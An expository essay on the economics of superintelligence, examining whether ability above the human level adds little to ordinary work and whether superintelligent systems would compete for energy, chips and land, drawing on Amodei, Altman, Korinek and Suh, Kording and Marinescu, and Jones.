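# Diminishing returns to superintelligence in ordinary work, and the case for resource competition among machine systems

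## The two claims and the terms they use

Superintelligence usually means an artificial intelligence (AI) system that greatly outperforms the best humans in practically all cognitive work. People disagree about how such systems would affect an economy. One view is that they would change little in most workplaces, because the work there needs no more than human ability. Another is that they would compete with one another for energy, land, materials and computing hardware, on a scale that everyone else would notice. These views answer different questions, so a person can accept both, reject both or accept only one. Explaining why requires careful definitions.

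### The claims

The sufficiency claim is that, for most ordinary tasks, raising intelligence above the human level adds little to the result. An ordinary task is one that employers and customers already pay people to do, such as bookkeeping, teaching, building or routine programming. This definition slightly favours the claim because it excludes anything no human can do, like designing a drug that halts ageing. The claim could still be false, because work that people do adequately might be done much better. For example, schools employ competent reading teachers, but some children still leave unable to read well.

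The competition claim is that superintelligent systems would compete with one another for physical resources on a large scale. "Compete" covers actions from outbidding a rival for a power contract to seizing its data centre, and "large scale" means enough to change what other buyers pay or whether they can buy. The claim applies only if several such systems exist. Its main theoretical support is instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means, such as resources.

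The sufficiency claim is about how much a more intelligent worker benefits whoever wants the work done, while the competition claim is about how useful electricity and chips are to the machine. Both could be true, because a system might close a company's books no better than a person does and still be able to use more electricity.

### Which machines count as superintelligent

The word "superintelligence" has recently acquired a much wider official meaning in the United States. Executive Order 14434, which President Donald Trump signed on 29 September 2026, directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" where they used to write "Artificial Intelligence". According to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"*, the new term takes on the existing statutory definition of AI, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for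 objectives that humans have set. This definition includes spam filters. The AI industry uses the word in a far narrower sense. The Week's *'Artificial' or 'super'?* cites USA Today's description of superintelligent systems as smarter and more capable than humans in every skill one can imagine. Both claims concern superintelligence in this narrower sense.

Writers have defined the range between human-level and superintelligent systems in different ways. *Intermediate Superintelligence*, an essay on the blog Second Thoughts from the period of OpenAI's GPT-4, uses its title for the stage when AI first becomes somewhat better than people at nearly all economically valuable work. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes "powerful AI" in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and able to work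 on its own for days or weeks. A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that Amodei pictures machines only a bit smarter than the smartest humans and gives no argument for progress stopping there. The objection matters because the sufficiency claim covers the whole range above human level, and evidence about machines slightly better than a laureate applies only to the bottom of that range.

### Level and quantity

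Level is how hard a problem a system can solve. Quantity is how many copies of it run, and how fast. Suppose an accounting firm must close the books of a thousand small clients, and each set takes a competent accountant one day. A thousand competent accountants finish in a day, while one genius working ten times as fast needs a hundred days. Now suppose one client's accounts hide a fraud too intricate for a competent accountant to recognise. The genius can find it in a morning, but a thousand competent accountants would all miss it.

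Copies and speed are both forms of quantity, but they are interchangeable only when a job divides into separate pieces. Reconstructing ten years of one client's monthly accounts takes 120 steps, which must be done in order because each month starts from the previous month's closing balance. If each step takes a day, a thousand accountants need 120 days, the same as one accountant. A single competent accountant running at a hundred times human speed needs a little over a day.

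Amodei separates these properties in his description of powerful AI. Besides its level of intelligence, he lists millions of copies running at once and a working speed roughly 10 to 100 times that of humans, and he calls the whole a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The sufficiency claim is only about how intelligent each copy is, so someone who accepts it can still expect enormous change from millions of cheap workers of human ability. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who founded the automation start-up Mechanize, lean towards this emphasis on quantity. In an interview that a blog excerpted as *The concept of superintelligence just isn't that useful* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel summarises their argument as saying that economy-wide acceleration matters more than the IQ of the smartest AI.

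Adding more copies also has limits. *Intermediate Superintelligence* predicts that a million Einsteins on a single project would spend much of their time on routine work or waiting for experimental results. Breadth also matters. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Jones (2025) distinguishes how well AI performs its tasks from the share of all tasks it performs. For example, a machine might read contracts better than any lawyer but be unable to attend a meeting.

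### Marginal return, complements and substitutes

The marginal return to an input is the extra output from a small increase in that input while all other inputs stay fixed. Economists apply the idea to labour, land and capital. Amodei proposed applying it to intelligence, and the vocabulary used here comes from his proposal. He wants people to ask "how much does being smarter help with this task, and on what timescale?" Benjamin Jones, an economist at the Kellogg School of Management, opens his paper with Amodei's passage and sets out to quantify it.

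His example is an air force, which needs both planes and pilots. Once every plane has a pilot, hiring more pilots does little. Planes and pilots are complements, meaning that each needs the other to be useful. Substitutes can replace each other, as gas can replace coal in a power station that burns either. Many pairs of inputs fall in between. Better route planning saves a haulage company some diesel, so planning substitutes for fuel up to a point, but the lorries still need some fuel to run. *Intermediate Superintelligence* gives a similar example, in which operating a crane takes considerable skill but the crane still limits the operator's output.

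Amodei's list of things that limit or complement intelligence includes the speed of the outside world, the supply of data, the inherent unpredictability of some systems, constraints from laws and habits, and physics. Complementarity also connects the sufficiency claim to the competition claim. If intelligence is useless without electricity, cheap and plentiful intelligence makes electricity the input that everybody is short of.

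Amodei's question assumes that "all other inputs stay fixed", but whether they do depends on the timescale. He points out that particle physicists have plenty of theories and too little data to choose between them, so greater intelligence might not help them much. It might, however, speed up the building of a larger accelerator, which would provide the data. The marginal return to intelligence in that field could be close to zero over a month and large over twenty years. The sufficiency claim is therefore incomplete unless it specifies a period.

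Amodei rejects the idea that better-than-human intelligence "will add very little". He credits the economist Tyler Cowen and the journalist Matt Yglesias with raising it as a serious concern, but doubts that either fully holds it. He rejects it because he can think of hundreds of scientific or even social problems on which a large group of really smart people would drastically speed up progress. This reply to the sufficiency claim is weaker than it looks, because open scientific problems are mostly not ordinary tasks, and a large group of smart people increases the quantity of intelligence as well as its level. Amodei also expects powerful AI to help build still more powerful AI, but with a smaller effect than many imagine, because the marginal returns decrease.

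### Four shapes of return

The gain from greater intelligence depends on how output changes with ability. The table shows four possible curves, using made-up numbers. Output at the human level is 100 in every column, and each step is an equal increase in ability.

| Steps above human level | Rising | Diminishing but unbounded | Saturating | Zero past a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
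| 1 | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| 2 | 160 | 130 | 130 | 120 |
| 3 | 220 | 137 | 135 | 120 |
| 10 | 1,200 | 159 | 140 | 120 |
| 100 | 101,100 | 204 | 140 | 120 |

With a rising return, each step adds more than the one before (20, then 40, then 60). With a diminishing but unbounded return, the gains shrink to a half, a third and a quarter of the original 20, but their sum exceeds any given figure if the steps go on long enough. Saturation means that output approaches a finite ceiling as intelligence grows without limit. In the saturating column, each gain is half the previous one, so output approaches 140 but never exceeds it (the table rounds the last two entries). The final column has a threshold one step above the human level, and ability beyond that point adds nothing.

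All four columns agree after one step, and the unbounded and saturating columns agree after two. Someone who had seen only machines slightly better than people could not tell from the machines' output which curve the machines were on.

A ceiling supports the sufficiency claim only if it is low. Few people would say that producing 40 per cent more from the same land, machines and working hours adds little to an economy. The unbounded column has no ceiling, but it might still satisfy the claim in practice. Output in that column takes 83 steps to double, so the lack of a ceiling would make no practical difference if no machine ever got past the third step.

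Intelligence has no natural unit, and the table uses equal steps only for convenience. If the scale spaced the upper levels further apart, the rising column would look straight or even diminishing. The saturating column would not exceed 140 on any scale. So whether returns rise or diminish depends partly on how people measure ability, but whether output has a limit, and what that limit is, does not.

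Jones gives an example of how the shape can depend on the way inputs combine. Two equally important inputs both start at 1, and only one improves. If output is their geometric mean (the square root of their product), raising the improved input to 100 gives 10, raising it to 10,000 gives 100, and output can grow without limit. If output is their harmonic mean, an average that the smaller number dominates, the same improvements give about 1.98 and then just under 2, and no further improvement can raise output above 2. The harmonic mean is the basis of a production model with a ceiling.

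### A world for each combination

Two claims are logically independent if each can be true or false regardless of whether the other is true. Describing one coherent world for each of the four combinations of true and false is enough to show that they are independent.

Suppose first that both claims are true. Software of human-level ability keeps the books, marks homework and writes routine code, and replacing it with a more intelligent system does not noticeably improve the work. Governments and laboratories have also built superintelligent systems for other purposes. One searches for larger prime numbers and another maps the galaxy in finer detail. Neither task has an end, and both systems can always use more processors, so they bid against each other for chips and power. This raises the price of electricity for ordinary work such as bookkeeping, which otherwise continues as before.

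The sufficiency claim would be true and the competition claim false if the offices stayed the same but each superintelligent system had a satiable goal, meaning one that a finite amount of resources fulfils completely or almost completely. One system might keep a city's water clean and another watch for asteroids, and neither would have any use for a second data centre. Imagining that nobody builds superintelligence would not make the competition claim false, because a conditional claim is not refuted when its condition is never met. *What will be left for us to work on?*, an annotated talk defending a framework called "AI as Normal Technology", describes something close to the workplace half of this scenario. It argues that no milestone in a company's laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work, but this concerns only the pace of change, which could be slow and still be large.

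The competition claim can be true while the sufficiency claim is false. This would happen if superintelligent tutors brought most twelve-year-olds to university mathematics, superintelligent planners halved the cost of a house, and every further gain in ability brought another saving, while the systems competed for land and grid connections to meet open-ended targets.

Both claims are false if the same tutors and planners transform ordinary work but don't compete for resources. They might not compete because their goals are modest, or because they all keep an agreement that divides the supply of power and hardware among them.

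Although the two claims are logically independent, one can still make the other more or less likely. If ability above the human level earned nothing in any kind of ordinary work, companies would have less reason to pay for superintelligent systems, and fewer such systems would exist to compete for resources. This link is weak because there are other reasons to build them, and an army or a physics laboratory may want one even if a bookkeeping firm does not. Competition for chips is equally weak evidence that superintelligence is worth having in ordinary work, since buyers may only want to run more copies of systems that are merely competent.

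## Tasks that need only a fixed level of ability

The simplest argument for the sufficiency claim starts from single tasks. Each task has a required level, the least ability needed to do it properly, and ability beyond that level doesn't improve the result. For example, a brilliant mathematician totalling a column of invoices gets the same correct figure as anyone else who can add.

This threshold argument also implies that sellers of AI will have to compete on price, speed and convenience once their systems all exceed the level a task requires. Customers then get the same result from each system and have no reason to pay more for the most intelligent one. Alastair Rushworth makes a similar argument about AI products.

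The price of a fixed level of AI ability has fallen very fast. *Three Observations* (2025), by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, estimates that it drops about tenfold every twelve months, and in September 2026 Epoch AI reported that the price of AI was falling thirteenfold a year. At Altman's rate, invoice processing that costs a company $1,000 this year would cost $100 next year and $10 the year after. The first fall saves $900 and the second only $90, so for a fixed number of invoices, further price cuts soon make little difference. Altman expects lower prices to lead to much more use, but that gain comes from doing a larger quantity of work.

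### An economy of 100 tasks

How much an economy benefits from a gain in machine ability depends on how many tasks lie just above the level machines have already reached. Suppose an economy consists of 100 ordinary tasks, each worth $1 million a year to whoever wants it done. A system earns the full $1 million for each task whose required level it meets and nothing for the rest. The best humans are at level 7.

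| Level of the system | Tasks that require exactly this level | Total value ($ million a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 10 | 15 |
| 3 | 30 | 45 |
| 4 | 35 | 80 |
| 5 | 12 | 92 |
| 6 | 5 | 97 |
| 7 | 3 | 100 |
| 8 | 0 | 100 |

Moving from level 3 to level 4 adds $35 million a year. Moving from level 6 to level 7 adds $3 million, and moving from level 7 to level 8 adds nothing.

The last row has a zero because people already do every ordinary task. If all of these tasks had sharp thresholds, the sufficiency claim would follow automatically, so anyone who rejects it has to argue that the model misdescribes ordinary work. Some work, such as litigation, has no fixed standard because the aim is to beat an opponent. In other work, such as teaching reading, customers would welcome better results than people now achieve.

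Returns can also rise again after a flat stretch. Suppose the example included 20 more tasks that nobody can do today, one of them halting ageing, and all of them required level 12. Levels 8 to 11 would still add nothing, but level 12 would add $20 million or far more. Nobody could predict that gain from the results at levels 8 to 11.

### Bounded and unbounded complexity

Economists have modeled automation using the same idea of a distribution of tasks. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) ranks tasks by complexity, which Korinek and Suh prefer to measure by the computation a machine needs to perform them. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can perform every task humans can. In their model, machines can do all tasks below a certain complexity at any moment, and that limit grows exponentially.

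Korinek and Suh's tasks are much smaller than the entries in a job description. Teaching economics, for instance, includes recalling theories, preparing slides and noticing when students are confused. They argue that new occupations only combine such tasks in new ways. Prompt engineering was a new job, but it consists of defining a goal, writing, reading and deciding whether to try again. Whether they are right affects how misleading a fixed list of 100 tasks can be. Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Mechanize, told Patel that consumption in the Industrial Revolution grew mainly through a greater variety of products. If Korinek and Suh are right, new products create more work, but not necessarily work that requires a higher level of ability.

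The effect of further progress depends on whether task complexity has a maximum. In the bounded case it does, and machines eventually pass it. Korinek and Suh simulate this happening in 5 years and in 20, the range that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton gave in 2023. Wages collapse before automation is complete, while output settles into growth of 18 per cent a year. The growth rate is (A − ρ − δ)/η, where A is the output from each unit of capital (0.5), ρ is the rate at which households discount the future (0.04), δ is the rate at which capital wears out (0.1), and η measures households' reluctance to let consumption vary over time (2). This gives 0.36/2, or 0.18.

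The complexity frontier does not appear in the formula, so once machines can do every task, making them more capable adds nothing to output. The economy then grows by adding computers, robots and factories. Output stops responding to further automation even earlier, when machines can do a share K/(K + L) of all tasks, where K is the stock of capital and L the supply of labour. Beyond that share, automating more tasks raises output only if somebody builds more machines. With equal amounts of capital and labour, the share is one half, and output is double what it was with no automation. With ten times as much capital as labour, the share is ten elevenths, and output is eleven times what it was with no automation.

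These results support the sufficiency claim less strongly than they appear to, because they depend largely on one of the model's assumptions. Korinek and Suh assume that a unit of capital performs an automated task exactly as well as a unit of labour does. Nobody in their economy can do a task better than adequately, so the model can't show whether better performance would be worth anything.

In the unbounded case, the share of tasks above complexity i is i raised to the power −λ, a Pareto distribution. Some tasks always remain, however far the frontier moves, so greater machine ability always brings further gains. In Korinek and Suh's example, machines take over 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year. If 39 per cent of tasks remain at the start, about 14 per cent would still remain after a century. Output grows at about 2 per cent a year and wages rise roughly in step, much as they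 have in rich countries over the past hundred years.

For ordinary work, an infinite tail of increasingly complex tasks is difficult to defend. Korinek and Suh justify the bounded case by noting that the human brain has finite computing capacity, and people already do every ordinary task. They also interpret the tail as jobs that a society chooses to reserve for humans, such as those of priests and judges. Superintelligence has no advantage in those jobs, because greater ability would not make a machine eligible for them.

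A long but finite tail is more plausible. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, works through an example in *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics*. He supposes that the share of tasks taking a person at least T hours is proportional to 1/T, and that the length of task AI can handle doubles every six months. Each doubling then halves the share of tasks left. Machines that can do half of an industry's tasks can do 31 in 32 of them two years later. The four doublings add 25, 12.5, 6.25 and 3.125 percentage points, even though the machines improve by the same factor each time. Barak calls the distribution a rough and unjustified assumption and notes that automation over the last 80 years has advanced far more slowly and steadily.

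### Altman's claim of super-exponential value

Altman holds nearly the opposite of the threshold argument. He writes in *Three Observations* that "the socioeconomic value of linearly increasing intelligence is super-exponential in nature." This means that each equal step in intelligence multiplies value by a larger factor than the previous step did.

Altman says that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, so each step up in intelligence might cost ten times as much as the last. If each step also multiplied value by ten, a dollar would buy the same value at every level of spending, but if the multipliers were 10, then 20, then 40, it would buy more as spending rose. He therefore sees no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop in the near future.

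He gives no data for the claim, and he runs a company that depends on such investment. His main example also relies on increasing the number of agents, not their intelligence. He describes a software agent with the skills of an engineer a few years into the job, which won't come up with the biggest new ideas and needs a lot of supervision, and then asks readers to imagine 1,000 or a million of them.

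He could make a better argument. The table of 100 tasks simply adds up their values, as if each task were useful alone. Suppose instead that each unit of a product needs one hour of every task, and that machine work is free. When machines do 50 of the tasks, each unit takes 50 hours of human labour and a worker produces twice as much as before. Output per worker rises to 2.5 times the original at 60 tasks, 3.3 times at 70, 5 times at 80 and 10 times at 90. Each further ten tasks multiplies output by more than the previous ten did, which is super-exponential growth. This also reverses the table's result for the last few tasks, since going from 97 tasks to 99 raises output per worker from 33 times the original to 100 times.

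Machine work always uses some resources, which lowers these figures a great deal. Barak uses a simplified version of Jones's model in which output per worker is 1/(ρ + (1 − ρ)/λ), where ρ is the share of tasks left to humans and λ is the productivity of machines relative to people. If machines are ten times as productive as people and humans keep one task in a hundred, output rises about ninefold instead of a hundredfold.

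Even if machines cost nothing, value stops growing super-exponentially once they can do every task. For ordinary work, that happens at or below the level of the best humans. Altman's claim could therefore hold up to human ability but not beyond it. For it to hold beyond that level, there would have to be a supply of tasks that no human can do, whose value grows faster than the cost of building machines that can do them. Altman expects much faster scientific progress, which might supply such tasks, but he also expects some industries to change very little.

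### Routine and genius work

The threshold model does not cover work that gets gradually harder to do well. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *Genius on Demand*, account for such work by distinguishing routine workers, who extrapolate from existing knowledge, from geniuses, who work out new knowledge for each question. They illustrate the difference with a story about the mathematician John von Neumann. Two cyclists start 20 miles apart and ride towards each other at 10 miles an hour, while a fly shuttles between them at 15 miles an hour. The cyclists meet after an hour, so the fly covers 15 miles. Von Neumann got the answer instantly by summing the infinite series of the fly's trips. His method was worth no more than the shortcut to someone who only wanted the distance.

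In the model, questions lie along a line from 0 to 1, and only the answer to the middle question is known. A routine worker's answer to a question at distance d from the middle is worth 1 − d/q, and beyond distance q it is worthless. A genius always finds the exact answer but spends more effort on distant questions, so the answer's net value is 1 − ηd², where a higher η means that new knowledge takes more effort to create. Agrawal and colleagues assume that AI geniuses are no more efficient than human ones. The table uses q = 0.25, with η = 1 for humans and η = 2 for AI.

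| Distance from the known answer | Routine worker | AI genius | Human genius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

A genius adds nothing on questions whose answers are already known. With these numbers, a genius adds most at distance 0.25, where the routine worker first becomes useless, so a manager with few human geniuses should assign them to questions at that distance before the most distant ones. Once AI geniuses are plentiful, the human geniuses move to the most distant questions, where their advantage over AI is largest.

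Routine workers keep their old questions only until managers reorganise. After that, AI takes over all routine work if its η is no more than 1/q², which is 16 in this example. Any AI that can give a worthwhile answer at the far ends of the line meets this condition, because its η is 4 or less, and 1/q² is always more than 4 since q is less than one half. So ability well above the routine level improves routine work in this model, except where existing knowledge already settles the question.

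Agrawal and colleagues do not address whether superhuman ability would add more, but their formula suggests an answer. A system that created knowledge at no cost would score 1.00 at every distance, which is about 1 per cent higher than a human genius at distance 0.10 and a third higher at distance 0.50. On these assumptions, the sufficiency claim holds for questions close to existing knowledge, as most ordinary tasks probably are, and fails for remote ones.

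Firms may also be slow to find uses for so much ability. Wladawsky-Berger (2026), summarising work by Agrawal and Gans, writes that the supply of genius-level AI may at first exceed demand by a wide margin. Firms will have to run pilots, audits and controlled comparisons to learn which of its proposals work in production. Low demand in the first few years would therefore be weak evidence that demand will stay low.

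### Reliability

A more serious difficulty for the threshold argument is that systems capable of a task don't always succeed at it. If a job has 100 steps that must all be right, a system that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time completes the job only 37 per cent of the time (0.99 to the power of 100). At 99.9 per cent a step, it completes the job 90 per cent of the time. A customer who tested single steps would hardly notice the difference, but the second system finishes about two and a half times as many jobs.

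The economist Michael Kremer built a theory of production on this multiplication in 1993. He named it the O-ring theory, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In his model, output depends on each worker's probability of performing a task correctly, all multiplied together, so one careless worker can waste everyone else's effort. Improving one worker raises output most when the others are already reliable.

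Besiroglu told Patel that the O-ring model is quite optimistic about growth, because a product of many inputs can increase without limit as any one of them increases. That is correct for inputs such as machines or hours, but a probability can't exceed 1. Raising reliability from 99 to 99.9 per cent multiplies completed jobs by about 2.5, while going from 99.9 per cent to perfect reliability adds only about 11 per cent more. The need for reliability raises the level of ability that many tasks require, but there is still a limit to how much more ability can help.

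Running several copies of a system can also reduce mistakes without making any of them more intelligent. Suppose three copies of the 99 per cent system do every step and the majority answer stands. If their mistakes are independent, each step fails about 3 times in 10,000, and the job succeeds 97 per cent of the time. The three copies would then beat a single system that is right 99.9 per cent of the time. They cost three times as much to run as one copy, but that is affordable when a fixed level of ability gets ten times cheaper every year.

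Copies of one model tend to share their mistakes, though, and voting can't correct an error that all three make. If half of the errors are shared, the job succeeds only about 60 per cent of the time. Some shared errors are easy to fix, for example with a second model trained differently or a program that checks the arithmetic. Others arise because the system doesn't understand the problem, as with the accountants who all miss the same fraud, and correcting these requires a higher level of ability.

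Evidence on AI systems suggests that reliability and level of ability tend to rise together. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, times people on software tasks and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Its 2025 figures for GPT-5, which Barak cites and METR has since re-estimated, were 2 hours 17 minutes for success half the time and 26 minutes for success 80 per cent of the time. The first figure is about five times the second, and both have been doubling at about the same rate. At Barak's assumed pace of six months per doubling, models would therefore take roughly fourteen months to reach 80 per cent success on tasks they now complete half the time.

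Barak compares this pattern to Elo ratings in chess, with each task as an opponent. A model whose rating equals the task's wins half the time. Under the usual Elo formula, winning 99 per cent of the time takes a lead of about 800 points, and 99.9 per cent takes about 1,200. If tasks behave this way, a system needs a far higher rating to satisfy a demanding customer than to first manage the task.

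The need for reliability still doesn't make the required level superhuman. Where people already do a job with very few mistakes, their ability must also be far above the job's rating, and a machine of human ability could match them. The reliability objection does hold for ordinary work that people often get wrong even when they check it, such as diagnosing unusual illnesses or estimating how long a large software project will take. A machine that made fewer mistakes than the best humans at those tasks would be valuable. However, some of the mistakes happen because nobody has the necessary information, and more intelligence won't supply it.

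### Broad automation

Someone can think that the quantity and breadth of AI matter more than its level of ability and still expect it to have large effects. Ege Erdil and Besiroglu expect explosive economic growth, meaning around 30 per cent a year. In their interview with Patel, Besiroglu compares talk of an intelligence explosion to calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Engines mattered, but so did changes in farming, transport, law, finance and cities. He doesn't think a shortage of good reasoning is the main thing holding back growth today.

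Besiroglu illustrates the economics with Nvidia's H100 chip, which then cost about $30,000 and, on some estimates, performs roughly as many calculations a second as a human brain. If it ran software as capable as a brain, it could earn a worker's wage of $50,000 to $100,000 a year and pay for itself in four to seven months. He infers that the economy could double in about a year, even without superhuman ability. The calculation leaves out the cost of electricity and assumes that wages hold up as the number of chips grows, although wages collapse in Korinek and Suh's bounded scenarios.

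Erdil and Besiroglu also think that jobs demand a wider range of abilities than they appear to. Erdil says travel agents spend only a small part of their working time booking flights, although people think of that as the job. Each job therefore has a required level for each ability it uses. A system far beyond human level in mathematics may still be unable to do a travel agent's job because it loses track of a client's plans over two weeks. Raising its weakest ability to the human level would be worth more than improving its mathematics further.

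In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Erdil and Matthew Barnett apply this to research and dispute the emphasis that Amodei and others place on science. They argue that a researcher's job takes much more than reasoning, so a system that could do all of it could also do most other jobs. They add that automating those jobs would be worth more than automating research alone.

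Patel's best counterexample compares adding a million ordinary people to the world with adding a million von Neumanns. Erdil conceded that the von Neumanns would increase growth far more. Since the two groups differ only in ability, the example shows a large return to ability, but only within the human range, because von Neumann was human. Patel and Erdil dispute whether the return continues beyond that range. Erdil himself thinks that making systems smarter than people is worth pursuing. Besiroglu says that "superintelligence" is not a very useful concept for predicting economic effects, because a system better than humans at everything could change little if it were very slow or expensive.

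### Specialised services or general agents

If most tasks require only modest ability, one could automate an economy without building any single superintelligent agent. Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) develops this possibility at length. It proposes thinking of advanced AI as a collection of services that perform tasks, which Drexler calls comprehensive AI services, rather than as a mind that pursues goals of its own. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. For example, a translation service receives a contract, returns it in Portuguese and stops.

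Drexler allows for agents, which he calls "a class of service-providing products", but denies that they are necessary for progress (quoted in Pablo 2022, on the Effective Altruism Forum). In his abstract, he also allows that services could eventually automate human tasks thoroughly. His proposal suits the threshold argument well because each service can have just the ability its task requires.

The essayist Gwern Branwen replies that general agents would outcompete specialised services. One reason to expect this is that passing work between services takes time. Suppose closing a company's monthly accounts takes nine services, and an employee spends 15 minutes checking each result and passing it to the next service. The eight hand-offs take two hours. An agent that chose its own next step would avoid them, and it could try another procedure if a missing receipt made the usual one useless.

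Since 2019, the AI market has favoured general systems, though not quite the agents Branwen described. Companies train one large model and sell it for thousands of different jobs instead of building a separate system for each. Many customers still use these models like Drexler's services, sending a bounded request and receiving a bounded answer.

The sufficiency claim could be true even if Branwen is right about which systems win. The agent in the accounting example wins on speed and convenience, as the threshold argument implies sellers will once ability is sufficient. It has to be general, but not better than a good accountant. His reply is stronger when the customer's request has no natural end. A request to make as much money as possible sets no required level, and a more able agent may always do better.

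## Physical inputs as a limit on what intelligence adds

Suppose a haulage company asks a superintelligent system to deliver as many loads as possible with the company's hundred lorries. The threshold argument does not apply here, because the request sets no required level of ability. If the lorries now run empty on 30 of every 100 journeys, perfect planning raises deliveries from 70 to 100, or by 43 per cent. After that, the company needs more lorries to deliver more loads. Intelligence helps people waste less of their labour and machine capacity, so its benefit is limited by how much they were wasting.

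*(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (Kording and Marinescu, 2025) builds a model of the whole economy on this idea. Kording's blog post about the model, *Intelligence saturation*, gives the example of a baseball batter, who could not reach every ball even with an infinitely smarter brain, because some balls are too far away and others too fast for human muscles.

### A physical sector and an intelligence sector

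Kording and Marinescu assign work that people can do remotely to an intelligence sector, and work that needs someone to be there in person to a physical sector. Surgery and classroom teaching count as physical, however much thought they take. The physical sector combines labour with physical capital such as buildings, vehicles and machines. The intelligence sector combines labour with AI capital, which they measure as computing power, adjusted for how much of it is in use and how efficient the algorithms are.

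If P is the output of the physical sector and I is the output of the intelligence sector, total output is

Y = [τP^ρ + (1 − τ)I^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The weight τ, between 0 and 1, measures the importance of the physical sector. The exponent ρ describes how easily one sector's output can replace the other's. The two outputs are complements when ρ is negative and substitutes when it is between 0 and 1. The table holds P at 1 and τ at 0.5.

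| I | Output if ρ = −1 | Output if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 4.33 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 30.25 |
| Unlimited | 2 | Unlimited |

With ρ = −1, output is the harmonic mean of P and I. However large I becomes, the 0.5 from the physical sector remains in the bracket, so output never exceeds 2. With ρ = 0.5 and I = 100, the bracket is 0.5 + 0.5 × √100, or 5.5, and output is its square, 30.25. Output in this case keeps growing as I increases.

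For any negative ρ, the ceiling on output is τ^(1/ρ) times P. If the physical sector earns a share s of all income today, unlimited intelligence multiplies today's output by s^(1/ρ). With ρ = −1, output can double if physical work and equipment earn half of all income, and rise fivefold if they earn a fifth.

### How high the ceiling is

Kording and Marinescu use a baseline ρ of −0.67, which corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 0.6. When one input becomes 10 per cent cheaper relative to the other, buyers increase their relative use of it by about 6 per cent. No direct measurement exists for physical and intelligence work, so they borrow an estimate of how easily American manufacturers substitute machines for workers. They set τ at 0.2 to illustrate a particular path of wages. They also try values of ρ from −1 to −0.1, and the ceiling varies enormously over that range, as the next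 table shows for τ = 0.2 and P = 1.

| I | Output if ρ = −1 | Output if ρ = −0.67 | Output if ρ = −0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| 1,000 | 5.0 | 10.5 | 163 |
| Unlimited | 5 | 11.2 | 9.8 million |

All three columns have a ceiling, but the ceiling in the last column is too high to matter. The model supports the sufficiency claim only if the two sectors are strong complements and the physical sector has a large weight.

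The full baseline economy has 1 unit of labour, 1.38 units of physical capital and 9 units of AI capital. Once AI does every intelligence task and all workers have moved to the physical sector, the equations give an output of about 4.4. Ten times as much AI capital raises this to 9.6, a hundred times as much raises it to 12.6, and no amount raises it above 13.9. The first tenfold increase provides more than half of the possible gain, although output still roughly triples between full automation and this limit of 13.9.

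Kording and Marinescu use the model mainly to study wages. When they hold both kinds of capital fixed and let AI take over more and more intelligence tasks, output rises throughout, but wages rise and then fall. Wages rise at first because the added intelligence makes physical workers more productive. They fall once so many people have moved into physical work that each additional worker adds little. Doubling physical capital makes the early rise in wages steeper and the peak higher.

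Kording and Marinescu also simulate an economy in which AI capital keeps growing and full automation takes five years. If AI capital doubles every six months, wages rise quickly and then level off. If it doubles every 24 months, wages rise more slowly but still do not fall. Wages fall before full automation only when the slower growth is combined with ρ = 0.25, which makes the sectors substitutes. After that, they grow again without limit.

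Returns can also diminish in a second way in the model. After full automation, I equals AI capital raised to the power θ_I. At the baseline value of 0.94, which comes from professional services, a hundredfold increase in AI capital raises I about 76 times. At 0.6, the lowest value Kording and Marinescu try, it raises I about 16 times. They call this another form of saturation, but it doesn't cap output by itself. With ρ = 0.5, τ = 0.5 and θ_I = 0.6, a hundredfold increase in AI capital raises output to 6.2 instead of 30.25, and further increases still raise it without limit.

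Because AI capital measures computing power, the model does not distinguish between how capable AI systems are and how many there are. A thousand competent accountants and one genius could represent the same amount of AI capital. The ceiling applies to both if greater ability affects output only through I. It would not apply to a system that invented a better lorry, because that would increase P.

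### Bottlenecks in research

Jones applies a similar equation to research. A project consists of many tasks, of which machines do a share γ and people do the rest. A parameter θ sets the strength of the bottlenecks. The more negative it is, the more the slowest tasks hold back the whole project. The laboratory has a fixed budget and divides it between machines and researchers so as to make progress as fast as possible. In his equation 8, the rate of progress is proportional to the budget divided by

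[γ(μ/M)^(θ/(θ−1)) + (1 − γ)(w/H)^(θ/(θ−1))]^((θ−1)/θ)

Here μ is the price of a machine and M is how good machines are at their tasks, so μ/M is the cost of one unit of machine work. A researcher's wage is w and their productivity is H, so w/H is the cost of one unit of human work.

If θ = −1, the inner exponents are one half and the outer exponent is 2. If machine work and human work also start at the same cost, set to 1, the expression equals 1. If machines then become infinitely good at their tasks, μ/M falls to zero and only (1 − γ)² remains. Progress therefore speeds up by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², which is 4 if machines do half of the tasks and 100 if they do 90 per cent.

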